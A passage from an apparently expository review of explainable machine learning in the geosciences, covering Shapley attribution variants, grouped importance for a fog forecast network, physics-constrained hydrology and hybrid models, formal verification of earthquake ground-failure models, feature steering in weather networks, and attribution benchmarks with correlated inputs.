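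Heskes and colleagues tried this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They assumed that the season affects the weather, and that the weather variables influence one another in ways they could not specify. They then compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 °C and both with just over 6,000 predicted rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season. Causal values divided the credit between the two, reflecting that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

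None of these three explanations measures causes. If the expert's order is wrong, the credit will be wrong too, and the error won't be visible in the output. The asymmetric version is especially sensitive to the order. Suppose an alarm goes off when exactly one of two independent switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. Knowing either switch alone leaves the chance of an alarm at one half, so all the credit goes to whichever switch is revealed second. When the alarm is on, averaging both orders gives each switch ¼. Declaring that the first switch precedes the second changes the credits to 0 and ½, even if the first has no effect on the second. Causal values take about as much computation as conditional ones, and Heskes and colleagues say that both can take considerably more than marginal values.

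### Physical groups and the fog forecast

Grouping avoids some of these difficulties by changing related inputs together. If a method replaces a whole temperature profile with one from another day, the temperatures at different heights remain consistent with one another. Krell and colleagues tested how much the choice of groups matters for FogNet, the coastal fog network described earlier. FogNet forecasts poor visibility 24 hours ahead at an airport in Port Aransas, Texas. Each of its 384 input layers, or *channels*, holds one variable, usually at a particular height and forecast time.

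They divided the input in three ways. The coarsest division had five groups, based on the physics of fog. The next treated each of the 384 channels as a unit, and the finest cut each channel into superpixels. They measured permutation importance under each division, using 2,229 test cases, and added up the finer scores within each physical group to compare the three divisions.

| Physical group | Importance from superpixels | Importance when shuffled as a whole |
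|---|---|---|
| 1. Wind at different heights | low | substantial |
| 2. Turbulence and humidity | low | substantial |
| 3. Temperature and relative humidity at different heights | almost none | substantial |
| 4. Surface moisture, vertical air motion, visibility | highest | lowest of the five |
| 5. Sea temperature and its contrast with the air | high | substantial |

Group 4 went from first place to last. It also ranked first when the researchers shuffled whole channels and summed the scores. A designer who saw only the superpixel results might have removed group 3 to simplify the network, although an earlier study had found that every group contributed to the network's skill.

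Krell and colleagues conclude that each division tests a different kind of dependence. Shuffling a superpixel tests whether the network depends on one small area of one channel when everything else is intact. Shuffling a group tests whether it depends on anything in that group, including patterns that extend over many heights and times. On this reading, the disagreement helps show the scale at which each group matters. Groups 4 and 5 matter even in small pieces, so the network probably uses local details there, while groups 1 to 3 matter mainly as large patterns.

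They give a meteorological reason for group 3. Fog often forms under a temperature inversion, in which the air gets warmer with height, and a single level can't show whether there is an inversion. But suppose a model used only the difference between two levels, at 14 °C and 16 °C today. Replacing the upper one with 24 °C from another day would turn a 2-degree inversion into a 10-degree one, so even a single level would look very important. Replacing both with that day's 22 °C and 24 °C would leave the difference unchanged. Low scores for small pieces are therefore more consistent with a network that pools many levels and cells than with one that compares two. They are also consistent with a network that averages redundant temperatures and has learned nothing about inversions.

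Other measures complicate the ranking further. Krell and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the five groups and found that group 4 pushed the forecast towards fog most strongly when the network predicted fog. Group 4 could still come last in the shuffling test because an input can strongly affect forecasts without improving their overall accuracy. They also retrained the network without each group in turn. Performance fell by fairly similar amounts, which suggests that a new network can partly make up for a missing group with the others. However, this test examines a different network each time, not the original.

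Domain knowledge enters this method through the choice of groups. A meteorologist drew up the five physical groups, but the superpixels are plain rectangles that may cut through a fog bank. Wind, turbulence and the temperature profile are linked, so shuffling even a well-chosen group can create weather that could not occur. Computing time rises steeply with detail. One run of the superpixel test took 80 hours, and retraining the network once for each of its 393,216 input values, at two hours each, would take about 90 years. The location of the important superpixels also varied among the three runs.

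Krell and colleagues had no correct answers to check the groups against, a gap that Krell later addressed with synthetic sea-surface data. Aas and colleagues propose a simpler way to use groups, calculating a Shapley value for each input and then adding the values within each cluster of correlated inputs to get the group's total. Any errors in the individual values carry over into that total. Higgs and colleagues suggest grouping connected regions or physically related variables into "super-features".

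### Combined variables in place of correlated bands

Chen and colleagues note that marginal and conditional values are the same when the inputs are independent, so the dispute between them disappears. They suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent factors. The geographer Alexander Brenning has developed a method of this kind for remote-sensing classification, where many bands and image dates are strongly correlated.

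The method leaves the model as it is and adds a translation step. If $T$ converts the original inputs $\mathbf{x}$ into combined variables $\mathbf{z}$, and $T$ can be reversed, the researcher explains

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = f\big(T^{-1}(\mathbf{z})\big).$$

The function $g$ makes the same predictions as $f$, but an explanation of $g$ attributes them to the combined variables. These may be principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the inputs, or combinations that an expert chooses.

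For the two neighbouring cells, let $m$ be their average and $d$ the first minus the second. The model is then $g = x_1 = m + d/2$. The average and the difference are independent in this example. Today $m = 2$ and $d = 0$, so marginal and conditional values both assign 2 to the average and 0 to the difference. The explanation no longer has to divide the cells' shared warmth between them. It can still distinguish this model from one that uses only cell 2, because on days when the cells differ, the value assigned to the difference has opposite signs for the two models.

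The calculation takes little compute because $T$ is usually a matrix. Choosing meaningful combinations is harder. A component that mixes twenty bands may be uncorrelated with the others but difficult for an ecologist to interpret. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on one another. Suppose a classifier uses near-infrared reflectance in spring and summer, and the researcher explains its predictions using the average and difference of the two values. Combining a lake's average of 0.05 with a crop's difference of 0.40 gives reflectances of 0.25 and −0.15, but reflectance cannot be negative.

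### Generated images and simulated climates

A generative model can learn a more flexible translation. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) does this for a network that classifies images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures from reflected radar pulses. The study trains one network to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a radar image, and another to recover the code from an image. It then applies Shapley values to the code. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, much as they vary across the training images.

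This method draws its knowledge from the training images and requires training two additional networks. A number in the code may not correspond to anything physical, so someone still has to work out what it controls. The generator may also have learned little about rare scenes. If the training images contain very little flooded forest, it may fill a missing part of such a scene with dry forest, and the explanation will then describe a change that the researcher did not intend. A generated image can also look realistic but violate a physical relation that the generator was not trained to respect.

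Climate scientists use physical simulators for a related purpose, to compare an event with a *counterfactual*, a version of the event in which one condition is different. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues that combined machine-learned weather forecasts with physics-based climate models. The study compared forecasts of heatwaves under observed conditions with forecasts for a world without human influence on the climate. The difference is an estimate of how much that influence contributed to the heat.

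In an earlier study, Trok and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks on climate simulations, then held the weather pattern of an observed extreme event fixed and varied the global mean temperature. Both studies change many variables at once, as a warmer or cooler climate would, so they avoid the mixtures produced by replacing single cells.

The physics in these studies comes from the simulator and from the scientist's choice of what to hold fixed. Climate simulations require a lot of computation, although researchers can often reuse existing runs, and the learned models require little. Higgs and colleagues caution that the results depend on the counterfactual assumptions and the accuracy of the models. If warming also makes a certain wind pattern less likely, holding that pattern fixed will show how hot the event would have been, but not how often it would occur. The comparisons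 estimate what a change in climate did to a heatwave. They do not divide a forecast among its inputs, so a researcher who wants to know which part of the map the forecasting model relied on still needs an attribution or a sensitivity.

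## The proposal to build the physics into the model

Explanations built from realistic states still describe whatever the model has learned, including its mistakes. Some researchers therefore propose building known physics into the model's training or structure, arguing that explanations will make physical sense only when the model does.

In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) make this case from the history of climate modelling. They distinguish *instrumental* understanding (knowing how well a model performs), *statistical* understanding (knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs) and *component-level* understanding (knowing which part of the model causes a particular success or failure). SHAP values and heat maps provide only statistical understanding.

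Climate scientists can often trace a model's behaviour to one of its parts. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues investigated why atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat away from the pole in the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the simulated clouds, and when they replaced the clouds' simulated effect on radiation with observations, the models implied that heat flowed towards the pole. A map of influential inputs would not have shown them which part to replace. O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that the parts of a climate model interact, so scientists can't always trace a behaviour to one of them.

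Their best example from machine learning is a weather network that became unstable in forecasts of ten days or more. Its designers traced the fault to a geographical mistake in the network's Fourier transform, which treats a latitude–longitude map as if its top edge joined its bottom edge, even though those edges are the two poles. Bonev and colleagues substituted functions designed for a sphere, and the new model ran stably for up to a year.

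### Penalties and built-in laws

The simplest way to add physics is to penalise violations during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\,(P - E - Q - \Delta S)^2$$

The law here is a river basin's water budget, in which precipitation $P$ should equal evaporation $E$ plus river outflow $Q$ plus the change in stored water $\Delta S$. The penalty's weight is $\lambda$. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) notes that researchers have used such penalties to enforce conservation of energy in neural networks that predict water temperature. A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, particularly in conditions missing from the training data.

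A stricter approach makes violations impossible. *MC-LSTM* (2021) did this for river flow by adapting the LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. In the adapted version, the memory holds water. With a single store $c$, precipitation $x$ and a release fraction $o$ between 0 and 1, the calculation is

$$m_t = c_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad q_t = o_t\, m_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t)\, m_t.$$

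If the store holds 80 mm, 20 mm of rain falls and the release fraction $o_t$ is 0.3, then 30 mm leaves and 70 mm stays. The network learns how to set $o_t$ from the weather, but for any value it sets, the water that leaves and the water that stays add up to the stored water plus the rain.

In an experiment that O'Loughlin and colleagues describe, Beucler and colleagues compared the two approaches by training networks to imitate convection on a simulated planet covered by ocean. An unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but in a climate 4 °C warmer, both the penalised network and the one with built-in conservation laws were more accurate. The unconstrained network's mean squared violation of those laws rose from about 460 to about 300,000 W² m⁻⁴, while the built-in version's stayed near one billionth.

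The penalised network's success means that predictions can improve without a physical law built into the architecture. According to O'Loughlin and colleagues, the advantage of building the law in is that a scientist can point to the layer responsible.

Some networks conserve water even when conservation isn't built into them. The LSTM in *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) conserved water about as well as river observations and a physical model did. The LSTM in *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* predicted flow accurately but did not conserve water.

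### A balanced budget that loses the snow

A model can obey a conservation law and still get the process wrong. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PECAN, a network built for a mountain basin in Colorado where much of the year's precipitation falls as snow and the river peaks in May and June. PECAN conserves water in every 4-kilometre grid cell. Its training data included river flow at two gauges but no measurements of snow or soil moisture.

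Water can leave a cell as runoff or through a "trash cell", which is meant to represent evaporation and other losses. Those losses should be largest in summer, but in the trained model they peaked around February and almost vanished in summer. Although its water budget still balanced, PECAN was discarding winter snow instead of storing it until spring, so it had too little water left and underestimated the river's flow in June.

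A second version of PECAN could add or remove water as needed. It added water in May and June, and its predictions improved. The added water mostly makes up for the discarded snow, but a hydrologist might mistake it for a real source, such as groundwater from outside the basin. The same ambiguity affects *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023). Relaxing the water balance in that paper's model raised the score for one year from 0.30 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The paper treats this as support for an unobserved exchange of water with the surroundings, but a process missing from the model could produce a similar improvement.

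The snow error does support the argument for understanding components. Wang and colleagues found the error by comparing the trash cell with independent estimates of evaporation and snow. The memory of an ordinary LSTM can't be checked in the same way because it has no physical units.

They also tested simpler models that treat the whole basin as one unit. The scores below are for river flow at the basin's outlet. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0.

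| Model | Trained on this basin only | Trained on 532 basins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Strict water conservation | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Relaxed water conservation | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The conservation constraint reduced accuracy when the models were trained on one basin and increased it when they were trained on 532. With 532 basins, it also cut the overestimate of total flow from 30% to 17% in the strict version and 10% in the relaxed one. These results are for a single river, but they show that a physical constraint does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

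### A learned part inside a physical model

Hybrid models keep physical equations and use a neural network for what the equations leave out. The weather model NeuralGCM, for example, attaches a learned component to a physics-based core. Hybrids are also useful for estimating vegetation properties from satellite images. *From Physics to Foundation Models* (Yu, Idris and colleagues, 2025) explains that physical models of reflected light are interpretable but hard to apply at scale, while purely data-driven models need many labelled measurements and have no built-in physical limits.

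Mensah, Aderinto and colleagues (2025), in *Physics informed Transformer-VAE for biophysical parameter estimation*, combined a network with PROSAIL, a standard model that calculates how leaves and soil reflect sunlight. The network receives the reflectances $\mathbf{x}$ in ten satellite bands and estimates physical properties $\mathbf{z}$, such as leaf area and chlorophyll. PROSAIL then calculates the reflectances that those properties would produce:

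$$\mathbf{x} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{z} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \text{PROSAIL}(\mathbf{z})$$

Training mainly reduces the difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. PROSAIL stays fixed, so each number in $\mathbf{z}$ keeps its physical meaning and field workers can check it.

Mensah and colleagues trained the network only on simulated data and tested it against field measurements. For leaf area, the network's typical error was 0.99, compared with 1.24 for SNAP, a widely used processor, and 1.16 for an earlier hybrid. For chlorophyll, it was 76.6, compared with 88.1 for SNAP and 42.3 for the earlier hybrid. All three methods rely on PROSAIL, so the comparison does not show how the physics affects accuracy.

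A network with the physics built in may still reproduce an image perfectly from the wrong leaf properties, because different combinations of leaf and soil properties can produce the same reflectances. The hybrid gives a range for each estimate to express this uncertainty, but the ranges can be far too narrow. At an English forest site, ranges that should have contained about 95% of the measured leaf areas contained only 10%.

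### Rules about direction and an earthquake in Christchurch

A *monotonicity constraint* fixes the direction of an input's effect. If stronger shaking should never reduce the predicted risk of ground failure, the model must satisfy

$$p_1 \le p_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(p_1, \text{other inputs}) \le f(p_2, \text{other inputs}),$$

where $p$ is the strength of shaking. Tree-building software can enforce this by rejecting any split that would break it.

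Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, measured the effect of such constraints. In lateral spreading, an earthquake liquefies the soil and the ground slides sideways towards a *free face*, such as a riverbank. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, of which 42% spread. The models had four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope and peak ground acceleration, which measures shaking as a fraction of gravity ($g$). Kumar set four rules:

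- **Groundwater:** predict no spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Shaking:** never lower the predicted risk when shaking increases.
- **Distance:** predict no spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face when shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** apply the distance rule at least where the slope is under 0.1%.

Kumar trained 33 variants of two kinds of model, XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for pairs of inputs. To test the shaking rule, Kumar varied only the shaking at each of 120 sites.

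| Models | Variants | Accuracy | Sites where the shaking rule held |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 12 | 74.0–84.2% | 0% |
| EBM, unconstrained | 4 | 74.6–80.1% | 3.3% |
| XGBoost, constrained | 12 | 68.3–70.0% | 100% |
| EBM, constrained | 4 | 67.9–70.5% | 100% |
| EBM, all four inputs constrained | 1 | 67.2% | 100% |

The constraints removed around half of the accuracy that the better models had gained over predicting "no spreading" everywhere, which would be right about 58% of the time.

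One possible reason is that all the data come from one earthquake. Each place has a single level of shaking, so a model could use shaking as a rough guide to location, and therefore to unmeasured differences in soil. The constraint would largely prevent this. If this is the reason, some of the unconstrained models' extra accuracy would disappear in the next earthquake, which would shake the city in a different pattern. Kumar's tests don't check this because they use sites from the same earthquake as the training data.

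The 100% figures apply only to the shaking rule. Kumar checked five representative models against all four rules, and none satisfied them all. The EBM with constraints on every input came closest, breaking only the groundwater rule by giving a site with groundwater at 5.003 metres a 50.3% chance of spreading. A monotonicity constraint can make risk fall as groundwater gets deeper, but it cannot force the risk below 50% at a chosen depth.

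### What a proof adds to a SHAP plot

Kumar checked the rules with *formal verification*, which either proves that a model obeys a rule for every possible input or finds an input that breaks it. This is feasible for decision trees because each tree divides the inputs into a finite number of regions and gives one constant output in each.

Kumar illustrates the method with two small trees whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means that the model predicts spreading. When groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the first tree gives 0.05 for shaking of at least 0.42 g and −0.1 for weaker shaking. The second gives 0.2 within 1 km of a free face and −0.3 beyond it. The possible totals are 0.25 and 0.1 within 1 km, and −0.25 and −0.4 beyond it. Both totals within 1 km are positive, so the model breaks the groundwater rule at every such site. The real XGBoost model has 100 trees, and a program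 called a solver searches the combinations without listing them all.

Ordinary testing can miss violations. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model at 1.6 billion evenly spaced points and found no violation of the distance rule. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, in a strip about 5 metres wide. A strip this narrow would affect few real sites, but the example shows that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model has no violations.

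SHAP did reveal the problem with shaking. In a plot of SHAP values across the test sites, the average influence of shaking fell sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g, where it should have risen. This is strong evidence of a problem but not proof, because the sites also differ in their other inputs. The solver proved it by finding a case in which raising only the shaking, from 0.42 to 0.52 g, lowered the model's score by 0.15.

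SHAP was less helpful for a single prediction. At a hypothetical site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model predicted a 91% chance of spreading. SHAP assigned +1.67 to distance, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater. These values may describe the model accurately, but the model's fault is the small weight it gives groundwater, and only someone who already had the rule in mind would notice. An engineer might otherwise accept the values as a sensible account of a steep, strongly shaken site.

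The proof's value depends on its rules. Kumar chose the thresholds for Christchurch and warns that other places need their own. The proof covers only the model's predictions within the input range Kumar specified, and does not establish what the ground will do.

### Constraints that leave the explanation open

Even a correct constraint may not settle which input deserves the credit. The two models of heat stress in cattle described earlier agreed on all real weather but gave opposite rankings, because they differed on an impossible mixture of 8 °C air and a 20 °C dew point. Suppose the designer now requires that heat stress never falls when either input rises. The score $m$ for the impossible mixture must then lie between the baseline day's 10 and today's 30, and the Shapley values are

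$$\phi_{\text{temperature}} = \frac{44 - m}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{dew point}} = \frac{m - 4}{2}.$$

The constraint rules out model B, which scored the mixture at 34. It still allows the credit for temperature to be anywhere from 7 to 17 and the credit for dew point anywhere from 3 to 13. Dew point ranks first if $m$ is above 24, and temperature ranks first if it is below 24. No weather record could show which value of $m$ is right.

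A false constraint does more harm. Suppose a designer requires predicted wheat yield to rise with June rain everywhere, even in waterlogged valleys. The model would have to attribute the valleys' poor harvests to something else, such as soil type, and the explanation would still look consistent.

### Physical concepts inside ordinary networks

Researchers can also look for meaningful components in a network that nobody designed to have them. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, tried this with Walrus, a large network trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They recorded its internal activity for flows with vortices and for smooth flows, then subtracted one average from the other:

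$$\Delta = \text{average with vortices} - \text{average without}, \qquad \mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \alpha\Delta$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the network's internal activity during a new prediction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They also rescaled the result to its original size. Adding $\Delta$ created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them from a swirling one. Similar directions made a fluid more or less diffuse and sped up or slowed down a simulation.

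The vortex direction even produced spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where fluid vortices do not exist. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned a general idea of rotation, but it may instead have learned what spirals look like. They also ask whether the network simulates valid physics after the change, and some results suggest that it merely alters the picture. In one test, subtracting the vortex direction inverted the pressure pattern when it should have flattened it.

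In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) checked the weather network GraphCast more strictly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a network's internal state as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a large learned set. One feature closely followed tropical cyclones. Strengthening it during a forecast of Hurricane Ida raised the winds and lowered the central pressure, and weakening it did the reverse. For moderate changes, the winds still matched the pressure differences that should drive them. At the strongest setting, a 50% increase, the storm became unphysical. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that the consistency may come from later layers correcting the disturbance.

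These features are harder to isolate than the cloud scheme of a climate model. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point. Each autoencoder spread the information about cyclones over several features, and those features differed from one autoencoder to the next. The best feature's overlap with real cyclone positions ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. In one of the five, the feature that best matched a cyclone's position was not the one that best matched its pressure pattern. A scientist who wanted to correct how GraphCast forecasts cyclones would therefore have no single part to replace.

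## Whether the explanation method or the trained model is at fault

An attribution map can look physically wrong because the explanation method misrepresents the model or because the model has learned the wrong relation. The map alone isn't enough to tell which has happened, and the proposed remedies differ. Changing the inputs that an explanation uses will help in the first case, and building in physical laws will help in the second.

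*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) gives an example of a test that counts against LIME although the network made the mistake. LIME correctly marks a bird's body as the important part of a photograph, but when a researcher blanks out the body, the network still predicts a bird.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built an artificial climate problem for which they knew the true attribution. They generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, meaning departures from the normal temperature for the time of year. Each map had 458 ocean cells, with the same correlations between cells as in real observations. They then invented a regional climate variable that depends on the map:

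$$F(\mathbf{x}) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each $C_i$ is a line with five bends that equals zero when cell $i$ is at its normal temperature. Neighbouring cells have similar lines. Because $F$ only adds up the $C_i$, the true contribution of cell $i$, relative to an ocean at its normal temperature, is $C_i(x_i)$.

A neural network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained just over 99% of the variance in the other 100,000, while linear regression explained 65%. The researchers then correlated each explanation method's attribution map with the true one.

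A follow-up paper, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), did the same for a convolutional network that had to decide whether circles or squares covered more of an image. The network was right over 99% of the time. Its scores below come from individual images.

| Method | Agreement with the truth, ocean maps | Agreement with the truth, shapes |
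|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | not comparable |
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | loses the sign | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, mixed rules | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

All the methods in a column explained the same network, so the differences between their scores come from the methods. The gradient scored near zero because it measures sensitivity, not attribution.

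In another test, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. This is like switching a temperature input from kelvins to degrees Celsius. Input×Gradient and most versions of LRP then assigned no importance to the interiors of the shapes, where the pixels were now zero. Since the network's predictions had not changed, this fault also lay with the methods.

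The shortfall on the ocean maps, by contrast, must come from differences between the network and $F$, even though the network explained 99% of the variance. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.8 on these maps, but it would return $C_i(x_i)$ almost exactly for a perfect copy of $F$, because each cell's contribution doesn't depend on the other cells.

### 360 networks and nine strengths of correlation

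Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, used this benchmark to find out what correlated inputs do to explanations. Their maps had 460 ocean cells. They began with the observed correlations and strengthened them in nine steps:

$$\Sigma_i = (1 - w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i J$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ is the table of correlations between cells at step $i$, $J$ is a table filled with ones, and the weight $w_i$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Each step builds on the previous one, so by this formula two cells that are unrelated in reality have a correlation of 0.1 after the first step, 0.94 after the sixth and over 0.999 after the ninth.

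For each strength, the researchers made training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps. They trained ten networks on each set, varying only the random starting weights, which gave 360 networks in all. They then explained 100 maps that the networks had not trained on, using the gradient, Input×Gradient and SHAP. They also tried LIME but dropped it because its explanations had practically no agreement with the truth. SHAP did much better on the same networks, so the poor agreement was due to LIME and not the networks.

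With 1,000 training maps, the average agreement between the attributions and the truth did not fall as the correlation rose, and at first it improved, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier. But the spread grew sharply from the sixth step onwards, with some attributions matching the truth closely and others poorly.

Larger training sets raised the average agreement. Krell and colleagues describe the agreement after training on a million maps as near-perfect at every strength of correlation, though the network in the original benchmark averaged only about 0.8 with almost as many maps.

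They conclude that the explanation methods described the networks fairly accurately and that the networks had learned different functions. When inputs are strongly correlated, a network can rely on any of many combinations of cells and reach the same accuracy.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call a collection of such models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001, according to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025). If $L(f)$ is the prediction error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model available, the set is

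$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the extra error that the researcher is willing to ignore.

A two-cell example shows why correlation makes the set more varied. Suppose rainfall depends only on ocean cell 1 and equals its temperature anomaly $x_1$. A model predicts $a x_1 + (1-a) x_2$, where $x_2$ is the anomaly in neighboring cell 2. Both anomalies have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The model misses a share $2(1-\rho)(1-a)^2$ of the variance in rainfall. Today both anomalies are 2, so the true credits are 2 for cell 1 and 0 for cell 2. The table gives the credits in models that miss no more than a given share.

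| Correlation | Largest share missed | Credit to cell 1 | Credit to cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.8 to 2.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.6 to 3.4 | −1.4 to 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 1.9 to 2.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The ranges stay centred on the truth but become much wider as the correlation rises, which is the pattern in the 360 networks. They narrow again when the models fit more closely, as networks trained on a million maps do.

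At a correlation of 0.99, two models that each explain 99% of the variance can differ even on whether cell 2 raises or lowers the rainfall. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Brunet and colleagues that found such reversals in models with nearly identical accuracy. It adds that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary model from the set of similarly accurate ones. That is enough for someone debugging that model, but a scientist studying the ocean needs to know whether the other models rely on the same cells.

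The Rashomon set also weakens the benchmark as a test of explanation methods. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue that a synthetic truth is trustworthy only for a network whose weights the researcher has set by hand, because a trained network may have found another solution. Their package supplies handmade networks for simple behaviours, such as one input cancelling another. Any error in the explanation must then come from the method or its software, and the tests exposed a discrepancy in a popular attribution library. But tests on handmade networks can't measure how often trained networks find a different solution.

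### Did the methods describe the networks accurately?

Krell and colleagues support their conclusion with two faithfulness tests. In the first, they set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero and check whether the prediction changes in line with the credit those cells had received. In the second, they give each cell five different values in turn and check whether the cells with the most credit change the prediction most. The scores barely changed as the correlation rose, whereas they should have fallen if the methods had been misrepresenting the networks.

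Like the faithfulness test on the decade maps, both tests use unrealistic maps, and the problem is worst when correlations are strongest. SHAP also runs the network on patchwork maps like these. A good score therefore shows that the explanation matches the network's behaviour on patchwork maps, which may differ from its behaviour on real ones.

The second line of evidence comes from running SHAP on superpixels, blocks of up to 8 by 8 cells, for four of the ten networks in each group. Agreement with the truth rose substantially between single cells and 2-by-2 blocks, so much of the disagreement had been about how to divide credit among neighbouring cells. In the two-cell example, the credits add up to 2 however the model divides its reliance between the cells.

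Krell and colleagues also calculated the credit for each block in two ways, by treating the block as one input and by adding up the SHAP values of its cells. The results were nearly identical, which they argue would not have happened if correlation had been corrupting the values for single cells.

The value for a block of inputs can match the sum of their separate values even when the split inside the block is an artefact. In the cattle example, an impossible mixture reversed the credits for temperature and dew point between the two models. Treating both inputs as one block would hide this, because the block gets the same total in both models, and the separate values add up to that total. For Shapley values with a fixed baseline, the block's value and the sum always agree unless three or more inputs interact.

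The benchmark was also unlikely to produce large artefacts. Because $F$ is additive, impossible mixtures could distort the attributions only where a network departed from $F$. A network that detects fronts or temperature inversions has to combine the values of several cells. FogNet seems to do this, and its explanations changed greatly with the size of the groups. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the additive function and the type of network.

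The way they strengthened the correlations was artificial too. They added the same positive link between all pairs of cells, which weakens negative teleconnections and eventually reverses them. At the strongest settings, the whole ocean warms and cools almost in unison, unlike any real ocean.

The experiment shows that the ten networks differed, because SHAP gave stable results for each one and only the starting weights changed from one network to the next. It does not show whether they differed on maps that could occur. In the two-cell example with a correlation of 0.99, the predictions of a model that uses only cell 1 and a model that uses only cell 2 typically differ by about 0.14 on real maps. They differ by 2 on a map where cell 1 is at 2 and cell 2 is at 0, but such a map would practically never occur.

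Marginal Shapley values depend on that map, and they give the two models opposite credits of 2 and 0. Conditional values would be about 1 for each cell in both models. One could therefore blame the models for behaving differently on impossible maps, or the method for evaluating them on such maps. The study included no conditional method, so we don't know how much using one would have reduced the spread in its results.

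### Retraining as a warning sign

When the truth is unknown, a researcher can still train several networks and compare their explanations. In the benchmark, the more closely the ten networks' maps agreed with one another, the more closely they agreed with the truth, in a roughly linear relation. Krell and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a sign that correlated inputs are influencing the explanations. They also recommend trying small superpixels to see whether the disagreement is only about neighbouring cells.

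Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, but it still needs care. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures how many of the most important inputs two models share, and cautions that a low overlap doesn't prove that the models work by different mechanisms. Agreement may only mean that the networks all learned the same misleading pattern, which can happen when they have the same design and training data. Retraining them with new starting weights won't expose the pattern, but testing them in unfamiliar places or climates may.

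### Crop yields and the choice of test data

Researchers usually measure a model's accuracy by *cross-validation*. They split the data into parts called folds, train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. Random folds can overstate accuracy when test sites lie close to training sites, as the Spanish pollution models showed. *Spatial cross-validation* instead holds back whole blocks of the map, so the model has to make predictions for places further from its training data.

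Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which $R^2$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how the researchers tested the model. Testing on spatial blocks can underestimate the model's accuracy when the samples cover the area evenly. For prediction, Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend folds that match the distances over which the model will be used, but they say modelling for explanation probably needs tests that force the model to extrapolate.

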